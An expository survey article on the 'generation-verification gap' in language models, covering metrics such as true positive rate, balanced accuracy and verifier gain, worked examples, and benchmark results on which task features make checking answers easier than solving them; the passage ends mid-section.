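# Task features proposed to make checking easier than solving for language models

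## What it means for checking to be easier than solving

A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can both answer questions and judge answers. Many methods improve a model's answers by having a model judge them. The first model writes many answers to one problem, the same model or another judges each one, and only the answers that pass go to the user or into the next round of training. This works when judging an answer is in some sense easier than producing one. That is true of only some tasks, and researchers have proposed several task features that might predict which.

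In a sudoku puzzle, the person who fills in the empty cells is the solver, the completed grid is the candidate answer, and a friend who checks the rows, columns and boxes for repeated digits is the verifier. The solver may try and abandon many placements, while the verifier reads the grid once. A model, a program or a person can take either role. A model that judges its own answers does self-verification, and one that judges another model's answers does cross-verification. "Verification advantage" is the general name for this kind of asymmetry, but it covers three separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

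### Cheaper, more accurate, or useful

One meaning is that checking takes less time or effort than solving. Wei mostly has this sense in mind in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly see whether it works. Wei also gives cases where the asymmetry disappears or reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. The effort of checking also depends on what the verifier has available. For example, an answer key makes it very quick to check a solution to a competition problem.

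For language models, the relevant measure of difficulty is computation, and checking often takes a lot of it. A verifier that reasons in writing before its verdict uses computation that could have gone into generating more candidate answers, as *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out. Verification should therefore be compared with what the solver could have done with the same computation. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its baseline, self-consistency, uses no verifier and takes the most common final answer among many samples. The reasoning verifier needed eight times the computation to match this baseline, and 128 times to beat its best result by 3.8%.

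The next claim is that a model is more accurate at judging answers than at producing them. For example, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) suggests that a model may answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" more reliably than "What is the capital of France?" This isn't guaranteed for every problem. When a problem has exactly one right answer, anyone who can solve it can also check a candidate by solving the problem and comparing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that this argument fails when many answers are right, because a solver needs to find only one and may choose an easy one. A solver asked for two graphs that differ in structure can draw two with different numbers of edges, but a verifier has to handle any pair it is given, including pairs with the same number of edges.

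The last claim is that checking improves the final answer, meaning that the answers a verifier accepts are right more often than the solver's answers overall. The methods described above depend on this claim, which neither follows from the accuracy claim nor requires it.

### Why raw accuracies mislead

Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of questions correctly and judges 60% of candidate answers correctly. Most of the apparent advantage in checking comes from there being far fewer possible verdicts than possible answers. If half the candidates are correct, a coin toss gives the right verdict half the time, while a random guess at an open question is almost never right.

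Chance level also depends on the share of candidates that are correct. If 90% are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a verifier would get by always giving the more common verdict, so in this example a verifier scores above zero only if its accuracy exceeds 90%. An experimenter can also raise a verifier's score by supplying wrong candidates that are easier to reject, such as "The capital of France is Banana" instead of "The capital of France is London", and correcting for chance does not remove this effect.

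It helps to measure a verifier's verdicts on correct and wrong answers separately. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the true positive rate (TPR) as the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) as the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Other fields call these rates sensitivity and specificity, and Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) call them completeness and soundness in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. The false positive rate, 1 − TNR, is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

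Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the two:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

A verifier that accepts every answer has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 0.5. Tossing a coin gives the same score. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive the measure from Youden's J, an older statistic in diagnostic testing that equals TPR + TNR − 1 and is zero for a guesser. They recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between judge models because, unlike ordinary accuracy, it does not change with the proportion of correct to wrong answers in the test set. It can still change if the answers become harder or easier to judge. For example, a new solver that makes subtler errors can lower the TNR of an unchanged verifier.

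### From verdicts to better answers

The two rates describe the verifier alone. To find out what it does for a solver one also needs the solver's accuracy, *a*. Among all the solver's answers, a share *a*·TPR is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *a*)(1 − TNR) is wrong and accepted. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is therefore

precision = *a*·TPR / (*a*·TPR + (1 − *a*)(1 − TNR))

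Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as this precision minus *a*. It is the improvement that rejection sampling, which draws answers from the solver until the verifier accepts one, would give in the limit.

Suppose a rather lenient verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.5, and the solver is right 60% of the time. Of 1,000 answers, 600 are correct. The verifier accepts 540 of those and 200 of the 400 wrong ones, so precision is 540/740, or about 0.73, which is 13 points above the solver's accuracy. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the same verifier accepts 810 of 900 correct answers and 50 of 100 wrong ones. Precision is then 810/860, or about 0.94, a gain of 4 points.

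| Solver's accuracy | Verifier's raw accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 6.7 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 13.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 13.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 4.2 |

Comparing the raw accuracies of a verifier and a solver doesn't show whether verification helps. In the bottom row, the verifier judges 86% of the answers correctly and the solver gets 90% of the problems right, yet verification helps. In the top row, the solver gets only 10% of the problems right, so a verifier that rejected every answer would be 90% accurate but useless.

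A little algebra shows what decides the matter. Subtracting *a* from the precision formula gives

verifier gain = *a*(1 − *a*)(TPR + TNR − 1) / (share of answers accepted)

For any solver that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the gain is positive exactly when TPR + TNR exceeds 1, or equivalently when balanced accuracy exceeds 0.5, whether or not the verifier beats the solver's own accuracy. The size of the gain depends heavily on the solver through the factor *a*(1 − *a*), which shrinks towards zero as the solver approaches being always right or always wrong.

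Whether balanced accuracy exceeds 0.5 thus shows whether a verifier helps, but not which of two verifiers helps more. Collot and colleagues compare two judges of safety violations on a test set where 8.3% of responses are violations. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75, which makes it the better choice for their purpose, comparing how often different models misbehave. Judge B has the higher precision, 0.41 against 0.32, because its ratio of false positive rate to TPR is lower. B would be the better choice for a filter that should let few wrong items through and may discard many right ones.

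Discarding right answers has a price when samples are few. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability of handing in a correct answer when one draws *N* answers to a problem, picks at random among those the verifier accepts, and counts it as a failure if it accepts none:

success = precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*), where *s* is the share of answers accepted

With the 60% solver above, *s* is 0.74. One draw gives a success rate of 0.54, which is worse than the 0.60 without a verifier, because the verifier rejects some correct answers and nothing replaces them. Two draws give 0.68 and three give 0.72. With more draws, the success rate approaches the verifier's precision, 0.73, but cannot exceed it. Only a better verifier or a better solver can raise that limit.

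### Gains within a problem and gains across problems

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a closely related quantity, the generation-verification gap, or GV-gap. Write *J*(*f*) for the average score of a solver *f* over a set of problems. For each problem, multiply the probability of every answer by a weight that depends on the judgement of a verifier *g*, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one again. If the weight is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest, this is simply filtering. Call the reweighted solver *f*[*g*]. Then

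GV-gap = *J*(*f*[*g*]) − *J*(*f*)

The gap is positive whenever the weights correlate positively with the true scores of the solver's answers on every problem. Song and colleagues also define a relative GV-gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the room left for improvement, because a solver that already scores 99% can gain at most one point and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. The choice of measure can change which solver appears to benefit more from the verifier. If every problem in the worked example is equally hard, the verifier adds 13 points to the 60% solver's score and only 4.2 to the 90% solver's. The stronger solver still has the larger relative gap, because it gains more than two fifths of the 10 points available to it, compared with about a third of 40 for the weaker solver.

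For a single problem and a verifier that only accepts or rejects, GV-gap and verifier gain are the same number. Over a whole test set they can differ widely, because the GV-gap reweights answers within each problem, while verifier gain uses precision pooled over all answers. For example, suppose a solver always gets the easy half of a test right and the hard half wrong, and a verifier accepts every answer to an easy problem and rejects every answer to a hard one. Pooled precision is 100% and verifier gain is 50 points, but resampling cannot improve any answer, because the hard problems have no correct candidates to find. The GV-gap is zero if the measure falls back on the solver's own answers when the verifier rejects them all, as Zhou and colleagues' version does. This verifier can tell hard problems from easy ones, which may help in deciding when to abstain, but it cannot pick the better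 of two answers to the same problem.

Real test sets also mix easy and hard problems to some extent. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time, but the measured rates for individual problems give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The pooled figure is still informative. Lu and colleagues found that it tracked the improvement from actual resampling, more closely with ten attempts than with three. But a large verifier gain on a test set of mixed difficulty does not by itself show that the verifier can distinguish good answers from bad ones to the same problem.

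### Three kinds of gap

The arithmetic so far is the same for all tasks. Davidson and colleagues object that people speak of a single generation-verification gap across settings that have little in common, and they distinguish three such settings.

A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it, as when someone cannot produce a name but can pick it out of a list. Experimenters can score both abilities objectively and, at least in principle, trace them to particular sentences in the training data. A computational gap arises when finding a solution takes more computation than confirming one, as with sudoku. Experimenters can score these abilities objectively too, but the skill draws on examples scattered through the training data, so it is hard to trace to particular ones. An aesthetic gap is the difference between appreciating good work and producing it. A reader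 can recognise the quality of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write as well, and language models have preferred the output of stronger models to their own without being able to match it.

The distinction limits where TPR, TNR and everything computed from them can be used. These measures require each answer to be either correct or wrong, so they fit factual and computational tasks but have no clear meaning for aesthetic ones. The distinction also makes it less likely that a single explanation covers all verification advantages, since a theory about how much work search takes has no obvious bearing on whether a model recognises a name.

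### What would count as a good predictor

The proposed explanations involve five features of a task. Some tasks have a short certificate, which is evidence that lets a fast procedure confirm that an answer is right. A completed sudoku grid is its own certificate. In some tasks, an error shows in one place, such as two sevens in the same sudoku row, and a verifier that finds it can reject the answer without reading further. Some tasks depend little on stored knowledge, so the problem and the candidate answer contain all that a verifier needs. The form of the answer may also matter, since a verifier has to judge different things in a choice among four options, a number, an essay and a proof. Finally, some tasks have a ground truth, such as an answer key, a set of tests or agreed rules, against which a program can compare a candidate answer.

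All five features sound plausible, partly because they vary together in the standard examples. Sudoku has a short certificate, errors visible in one place, no need for outside facts, a fixed answer format and rules that settle every dispute. A question about an obscure historical date differs from it in several of these respects. Lu and colleagues explain the contrast between puzzles and fact questions by citing certificates for puzzles and stored knowledge for fact questions, but this contrast alone cannot show how much each contributes.

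A good predictor has to forecast the verification advantage on tasks that didn't suggest it, with the other features held fixed. The measure of that advantage must be specified, because a feature that reduces the effort of checking may leave the GV-gap unchanged. The solver's accuracy and the subtlety of the wrong answers also need to be comparable across tasks. If accuracy differs, the factor *a*(1 − *a*) will produce differences in gain unrelated to verifiability. For instance, giving a model the same question first in open form and then with four options changes the form of the answer but not the underlying fact. It also makes the question easier to solve, so the comparison has to allow for that. Few published comparisons are this careful. Song and colleagues call their analysis of why some tasks allow self-improvement largely post hoc, and they leave to future work a metric that would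 predict whether a given task does.

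## How results differ from one domain to another

Any proposed feature has to fit the results researchers already have. Checking generally helps language models more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions. There are exceptions, and some older results look different after accounting for how the experimenters scored them.

### Summaries, sums and puzzles

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared how well OpenAI's models could write an answer, judge an answer, and write a critique that names a flaw in it. They trained each model on all three tasks together so that the verifier would have the same knowledge as the solver.

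The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a short story. In four other tasks, a program could judge both the answer and the critique. In the addition task, the model adds two six-digit numbers, and a critique identifies a wrong digit and gives its correct value. In 3-SAT, the model looks for true and false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula, and a critique identifies a clause that fails. In the alphabetising task, the model sorts words, and a critique identifies a missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order. In RACE, the model answers multiple-choice questions about a passage, and a critique identifies a wrongly answered question and gives the right option.

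To compare these abilities on one scale, the team sampled two answers to the same question and used either the model's verdicts or its critiques to choose between them. They measured how useful the checking was by the improvement over a single answer. Because both answers are to the same question, a verifier can't score higher by recognising which questions are hard, as it can under a pooled measure such as verifier gain.

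Choosing among answers by verdict or by critique beat taking a single answer, except where a model could not do the task at all. Verdicts worked better than critiques on summaries and 3-SAT, while critiques worked better on addition and RACE. However, the critiques had some outside help that the bare verdicts did not. A program, or a person for summaries, checked whether each critique was valid, so a model could point to a digit that might be wrong and let the program check it.

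The benefit on addition is surprising because checking a sum takes about as much work as adding. It probably arises because the team sampled the answers with some randomness, so a mistake made when adding might not recur when checking. The team also trained the models on 100,000 example verdicts, which few verifiers in later studies received.

These results show little about where checking fails. Saunders and colleagues picked synthetic tasks on which critiques are easier to evaluate than answers, and adjusted the difficulty until most models could do them with effort. The summary results have a different weakness, because their ground truth comes from people, who miss many flaws. When one person wrote a summary with a deliberate flaw, others found the flaw only 27% of the time unaided and 45% with the model's critiques.

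### Two benchmarks called CriticBench

Two groups independently named their benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) CriticBench. Despite the name, both measure a critique only by its verdict.

In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) collected about 1,000 answers written by Google's PaLM-2 models to questions from each of three sources. GSM8K contains school-level arithmetic word problems, HumanEval asks for short Python programs, and TruthfulQA, used here in its multiple-choice form, asks questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Half the answers in each set are right, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy and chance is 50%. The wrong answers were chosen to be convincing. For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, they reach the wrong result that the model gives most often, and for HumanEval, they are programs that pass most but not all of their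 tests.

Small and medium-sized models judged answers at about chance level on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and HumanEval. The largest model, PaLM-2-L, did better on the first two but reached only 54.14% accuracy on HumanEval. At that level, TPR + TNR − 1 is about 0.08. If such a verifier accepted half of all answers, it would raise the accuracy of a solver that is right half the time by about 4 percentage points.

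The domains differed even more when the PaLM-2 models judged their own answers. Larger models did better on GSM8K, but models of every size stayed near chance on TruthfulQA. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because a misconception that leads a model to a wrong answer will also lead it to accept that answer, whereas a second look is likely to reveal an arithmetic slip. That is plausible, but the data do not isolate this cause, because TruthfulQA also differs from GSM8K in the form of its answers. HumanEval is harder because of how the team selected its problems. It has only 164, so they removed the easy ones and kept those that the models almost never solve.

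Even in the favourable domain, the practical benefit was modest. When each model discarded the GSM8K answers it judged incorrect before a majority vote, PaLM-2's accuracy rose from 91.3% to 92.7% and GPT-4's from 95.8% to 96.2%.

*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) is broader, with 17 models and 3,825 answers from 15 datasets in five domains. The domains are mathematics; code; commonsense reasoning, which includes questions of fact; symbolic reasoning about tables, coloured objects and dates; and "algorithmic" tasks, in which a model counts the objects in a list or repeats a phrase according to instructions. The paper measures solving by accuracy and checking by F1 on the wrong answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of rejected answers that are wrong and the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects.

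For the average model, F1 is higher than accuracy in mathematics and code, and far lower in the algorithmic tasks. Lin and colleagues conclude that models are better at checking tasks that depend on logic than tasks that depend on detail. But F1 depends on the share of answers that are wrong, *w*, which differs widely between their domains. A verifier that decides by coin toss scores *w*/(*w* + ½), and one that rejects every answer scores 2*w*/(1 + *w*). The table lists these two baselines with the published scores.

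| Domain | Wrong answers (%) | F1 of a coin toss | F1 of rejecting everything | Average of 15 models: accuracy / F1 | GPT-4: accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66 | 57 | 80 | 35 / 48 | 69 / 93 |
| Code | 63 | 56 | 77 | 38 / 49 | 75 / 91 |
| Commonsense | 44 | 47 | 61 | 49 / 54 | 64 / 72 |
| Symbolic | 35 | 41 | 51 | 70 / 50 | 93 / 91 |
| Algorithmic | 34 | 41 | 51 | 65 / 27 | 95 / 64 |

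The average model checks answers worse than a coin toss in mathematics and code, where it seemed to check better than it solves, but better than a coin toss in commonsense and symbolic reasoning. GPT-4 beats the coin toss in every domain, by 50 points in symbolic reasoning, about 36 in mathematics and code, 25 in commonsense reasoning and 23 in the algorithmic tasks. These margins may slightly overstate GPT-4's advantage because the team used it to help label the answers, although people resolved the cases where it disagreed with the automatic labels.

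The weak result on counting and copying remains after this correction, which is odd because GPT-4 solves 95% of these tasks itself. If it had solved each task from scratch and compared answers, its F1 would have been about 92, not 64. So a model that can solve a task does not necessarily use that ability when it checks someone else's answer. GPT-4 may have only read the candidate's reasoning and found nothing wrong with it.

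The two benchmarks give different results on code. Both use HumanEval, but PaLM-2-L was barely above chance on one, and GPT-4 was far above chance on the other. The wrong programs also differed, since Luo and colleagues selected near misses. A domain can therefore seem hard to check because of the model tested and the errors chosen.

### Critique benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Newer critique benchmarks are of limited help in comparing domains. *RealCritic* (2025) scores a critique by whether it leads to a correct revised answer, which is a stricter test than scoring a verdict of correct or incorrect. Its eight tasks consist of five sets of open-ended mathematics problems and three sets of general multiple-choice questions, so a difference in results between those domains may come from the answer format. CriticEval covers nine domains, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of expert-annotated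 solutions with and without flaws. However, CriticEval asks for written critiques and numerical ratings, to which TPR and TNR do not directly apply.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) tests more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, on questions from 44 branches of mathematics. It uses mathematics because people can often check a claim about one error in a long solution even when they cannot check the whole solution. The benchmark relies on these checks, so it leaves out domains where such claims are hard to settle.

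*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) provides some indirect evidence by sorting the errors in long written reasoning by type. In mathematics, the most common are errors of reasoning (25.3%), understanding (15.7%) and calculation (15.4%). In physics, chemistry and biology, errors of understanding are the most common (20.4%), and errors of knowledge and reasoning account for 17.3% each. These figures fit the suggestion that models go wrong for different reasons in different domains. But they describe the errors that solvers make, and a common type of error may still be easy to catch.

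### Thirty-seven models as solvers and verifiers

Lu and colleagues made the fullest recent comparison of domains, testing 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine datasets. They sort the models into seven families. Llama3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 each count as two families, one of base models, which have only learned to predict text, and one of post-trained models, which were trained further to follow instructions or to reason at length. The seventh family, DeepSeek, consists of Qwen models that the company DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. Five of the seven families therefore descend from Qwen, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

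Each verifier received the problem and the solver's response, without an answer key or any tools, and reasoned in writing before giving its verdict. Its instructions were to judge whether the solver's reasoning was sound, which suggests that it saw the worked solution as well as the final answer. Lu and colleagues discarded any output without a final answer in the required format. Every model both solved and verified problems, so they could compare self-verification with verification by another model from the same family and by one from a different family. Most of these comparisons use the 21 post-trained models.

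Gains were smallest when models verified their own answers, slightly larger when they verified answers from models in the same family, and largest when they verified answers from other families. Models that solve more problems also judge more accurately overall, but this does not make them better at improving their own answers. Stronger solvers accept a larger share of wrong answers than weaker solvers do when judging their own work or that of models in the same family, but a slightly smaller share when judging work from other families.

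Self-verification added almost nothing for the post-trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solver outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases don't show that the checks catch errors. If the explanation is right, the gain from a separate check understates how much checking helps these models, because the solver's score already includes part of the benefit.

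A comparison of the Qwen families before and after post-training supports this. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, it also led the models to accept a larger share of their own wrong answers. The gain from self-verification fell, while the gain from verification by a model from another family rose. Larger models were earlier found to be better at judging their own arithmetic, but in these newer models that does not translate into larger gains from self-verification. Song and colleagues found that the GV-gap in self-verification grows with the computation spent on pre-training, but they studied older base models. Lu and colleagues likewise see more self-improvement in Llama3 and Qwen2.5 than in Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

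Similarity between solver and verifier also seems to matter. Lu and colleagues compared solutions from 12 of the post-trained models by converting them into lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. The gain fell as similarity rose among the 108 pairs from different families, but gains among the 24 pairs from the same family were too small to show a clear trend. Measuring similarity by the probability that the verifier assigns to the solver's text gave the same result for pairs from different families.

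Similarity may not be the whole cause, however. Two strong solvers will often write similar solutions because both are right, and the factor *a*(1 − *a*) leaves a verifier less to gain when the solver is strong. This factor does not directly affect the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, so the rise in that share is better evidence of bias. But that share may also rise because a strong solver's few errors are harder to spot.

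### Which of the nine datasets gained

Three of the datasets are synthetic, with 1,000 problems each. The Sudoku grids have 12 empty cells out of 81. The 3SAT formulas have between two and eight variables and as many clauses, so there are at most 256 possible assignments. The matrix problems ask for the product of two 4 × 4 matrices with integer entries from −5 to 5. The problems in all three datasets are small enough that a verifier could solve them from scratch.

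Two more datasets, GSM8K and a set of 963 problems from the AIME (an American high-school competition), test mathematics. The other four are CSQA (commonsense questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and two parts of the exam collection MMLU, one on the social sciences and one on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

On average across all verifiers, datasets that are easier to solve are also easier to judge correctly. Luo and colleagues had found a similar pattern in single questions, where models judged answers less accurately when they were uncertain of the answer themselves. Lu and colleagues also found larger gains on easier datasets when another model did the checking, but not when a model checked its own answers.

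The datasets also fall into two groups. Gains were larger in all three kinds of pairing on AIME, GSM8K, 3SAT and Sudoku, where verifier accuracy was high relative to solver accuracy. They were smaller on CSQA, GPQA, both parts of MMLU and matrix multiplication. Self-verification still gained little on any dataset. AIME was an exception to the general trend, and Lu and colleagues suggest that some models may have been trained on similar problems.

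Their explanation relies on short certificates for Sudoku and 3SAT, and on stored knowledge for CSQA, GPQA and MMLU. They say there is no shortcut for checking a matrix product. For GSM8K and AIME, they note only that the mathematics is at high-school level. The table compares all nine datasets on the five proposed features. Some entries are judgement calls, especially in the column on errors.

| Dataset | Gain | Short certificate | Error in one place | Stored knowledge | Form of the answer | Ground truth |
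|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Larger | Yes, the filled grid | Yes, a repeated digit | Rules only, given in the prompt | 9 × 9 grid | Rules |
| 3SAT | Larger | Yes, the assignment | Yes, a false clause | Rules only, given in the prompt | List of true/false values | Rules |
| GSM8K | Larger | Not in general | Often, a wrong step | Little | Number | Answer key |
| AIME | Larger | Not in general | Often, a wrong step | Some, such as standard theorems | Whole number, 0 to 999 | Answer key |
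| Matrix multiplication | Smaller | No obvious one | A wrong entry, visible only on recomputing it | Rules only, given in the prompt | 4 × 4 grid of numbers | Answer key |
| CSQA | Smaller | No | Rarely | Everyday knowledge | Choice of five options | Answer key |
| MMLU (social sciences) | Smaller | No | Rarely | Much | Choice of four options | Answer key |
| MMLU (STEM) | Smaller | No | Sometimes, in a calculation | Much | Choice of four options | Answer key |
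| GPQA | Smaller | No | Sometimes, in a calculation | Much | Choice of four options | Answer key |

The four knowledge datasets are the only multiple-choice tests among the nine datasets, so these results cannot separate the effect of needing stored knowledge from the effect of offering options. The options could matter by themselves because a solver that guesses among four is right a quarter of the time, which raises its accuracy and leaves less room for the verifier to do better. The STEM part of MMLU includes mathematics questions, so results for its individual subjects might help distinguish the two effects.

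Matrix multiplication is the most informative dataset in the table because it shows that neither independence from stored knowledge nor an open answer format is enough to make checking worthwhile. The problem contains everything a verifier needs, there are no options to choose from, and the right answer is unique and exact. Checking still doesn't help as it does with Sudoku, because a verifier has to redo most of the work to see that a product is right. The counting tasks in Lin and colleagues' benchmark also need no outside facts, and even GPT-4 judged them poorly.

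Checking did help on the addition task of Saunders and colleagues, which also needs no facts and offers no obvious shortcut. Their verifiers were trained on verdicts and the measure was different, so the results don't contradict each other. But they do suggest that a small gain on exact calculation is not a fixed property of the task.

A short certificate cannot fully explain the results either, because GSM8K and AIME gained without one. The column on errors matches the results most closely, but how well it fits depends on how one classifies matrix multiplication. Checking a single entry takes only four multiplications, and one wrong entry is enough to reject the whole product, but a wrong entry doesn't look wrong until someone recomputes it. The same is true of many arithmetic slips in GSM8K, although a verifier can notice a misread question just by reading. Benchmarks that ask for the first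 wrong step in a solution test this feature more directly. Ground truth cannot explain the grouping, because every dataset must have it for anyone to calculate a gain.

Nine datasets are few for choosing among five features, especially because the four knowledge datasets have nearly the same features and so amount to little more than one observation. Some are also small, with 198 questions in GPQA and just over 300 in each part of MMLU. Removing just matrix multiplication would make "needs little stored knowledge" and "is not multiple choice" fit the results perfectly.

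Verifier gain adds further uncertainty because it pools easy and hard problems. The AIME problems, which date from 1983 to 2025, range from fairly easy to very hard. The comparison also doesn't control for the solvers' accuracy or the subtlety of their errors, both of which can differ between datasets. Zhou and colleagues study two related factors, problem difficulty and solver capability.

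## Difficulty and the source of the answers as rival explanations

Some datasets may look hard to check because their problems are difficult or because of which solver wrote the answers, not because of the kind of task. Zhou and colleagues varied both factors in three domains, so their study gives some idea of how much of the difference between domains these factors could explain.

The problems came from 12 benchmarks and covered three domains. Eight benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to competition level. The knowledge domain had 1,196 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The natural-language reasoning domain had 901 questions from GPQA and two logic benchmarks, ReClor and FOLIO. Fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o each acted as both solver and verifier.

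Each of the 15 models answered every problem 64 times. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its answers that are correct, and the problem's difficulty score is the average pass rate across models, so a high score means an easy problem. Each verifier then judged eight of each solver's answers to each problem, four right and four wrong when the samples included enough of both. The verifier was given the worked solution but no reference answer, and wrote an explanation before its verdict.

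### Hard problems lead to false rejections

The true positive rate (TPR) rose steadily from the hardest quarter of the problems to the easiest in all three domains, but the true negative rate (TNR) showed no consistent trend. Harder problems therefore made verifiers reject more correct answers without making them reliably worse at catching incorrect ones. The exceptions were the "thinking" versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which reason at length. Their TNR also rose as the problems got easier.

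The mix of solvers changes with difficulty, so these trends may not reflect difficulty alone. Correct answers to the hardest problems come mostly from strong solvers, and verifiers accept strong solvers' correct answers slightly more often. That should raise TPR on hard problems, so the true effect of difficulty on TPR may be larger than the measured one. Wrong answers to the easiest problems come mostly from weak solvers, whose errors are easier to catch, so the lack of a trend in TNR is harder to interpret.

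Zhou and colleagues suggest that verifiers often check an answer by solving the problem again and comparing results. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in five different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Bob chooses among six balls, two of which have the same colour. Returning either of those two gives the bags the same contents, so the probability of this is 2/6, or 1/3. A small model got this right, but GPT-4o, acting as verifier, assumed that Bob had to return one particular ball, calculated 1/5, and rejected the answer.

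To see how common this is, the team had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read GPT-4o's explanations. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solving. The remaining 60% or so need another explanation. GPT-4o may not have worked out a full solution even in the 39.1%, because the team told GPT-4.1-mini to count any partial or implied claim about the right answer as solving. On one set of 181 mathematics problems, GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens (word fragments) to check an answer and 482 to solve a problem, so if it does solve the problem again when checking, it seems to take shortcuts.

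Some of the false rejections may also be reasonable, because the verifier is instructed to identify any mistakes, while an answer counts as correct here if its final result is correct, whatever the reasoning. Correct results probably come from luck or flawed reasoning more often on hard problems, especially multiple-choice ones.

### What solving again and comparing would do by itself

Let *v* be the probability that the verifier solves the problem correctly. Let *m* be the probability that, when it fails, it reaches the same wrong answer as a wrong candidate. If the problem has only one right answer and the verifier relies entirely on the comparison, then

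TPR = *v*

TNR = 1 − (1 − *v*)*m*

As problems get harder, TPR falls as fast as *v*, while TNR hardly changes if *m* is small. Zhou and colleagues observed roughly this pattern in ordinary models.

The size of *m* depends on how many answers are possible. If there are *k* options and wrong answers are spread evenly over the *k* − 1 incorrect ones, *m* is 1/(*k* − 1). For open-ended answers, *m* may be close to zero. The table shows the balanced accuracy this strategy would give.

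| Verifier's own accuracy (*v*) | 3 options | 4 options | 10 options | Open answer (*m* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

A verifier of this kind beats chance only if *v* exceeds 1/*k*, the accuracy of a random guess. Zhou and colleagues found verifiers below chance on hard natural-language reasoning problems. They explain that FOLIO, which asks whether a conclusion follows from some premises, allows only "yes", "no" and "uncertain", and that the average model does worse than random guessing on problems with a difficulty score under 0.3. They did not find below-chance verifiers in mathematics, where answers are open, or in MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. So one domain can look much harder to check than another because of difficulty and the number of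 options alone.

Actual verifiers don't consistently solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On mathematics problems with a score between 0.2 and 0.3, Qwen3-32B solves about 60% and judges answers with a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. Solving and comparing would give about 0.8 if its wrong answers never matched the candidates' wrong answers, and would fall to 0.7 only if they matched half the time. *S2J* (2025) calls the probability that a model misjudges an answer to a problem it can solve the "solve-to-judge gap", and reports that such failures are frequent. GPT-4's poor verdicts on counting tasks that it could solve itself are probably another example.

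Zhou and colleagues also changed the instructions to one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, telling it either to solve the problem first or to grade the candidate step by step. The trends in TPR and TNR stayed the same. A better test of the mechanism would discourage solving, as does a baseline prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) that tells the verifier to inspect the given steps and not to write a new solution. Comparing that prompt with a solve-first prompt on hard problems would show how many false rejections come from solving again.

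### Strong solvers make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues compared the solvers on the same problems. For TNR, they kept only the problems that every solver got wrong at least once, and for TPR, only those that every solver got right at least once. They then drew one answer per problem from each solver.

TPR was mostly above 0.7 whichever model wrote the answer. As solvers got stronger, TPR rose slightly but TNR fell sharply. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. The same trend appeared in all three domains and for nearly every verifier, including the two that reason at length.

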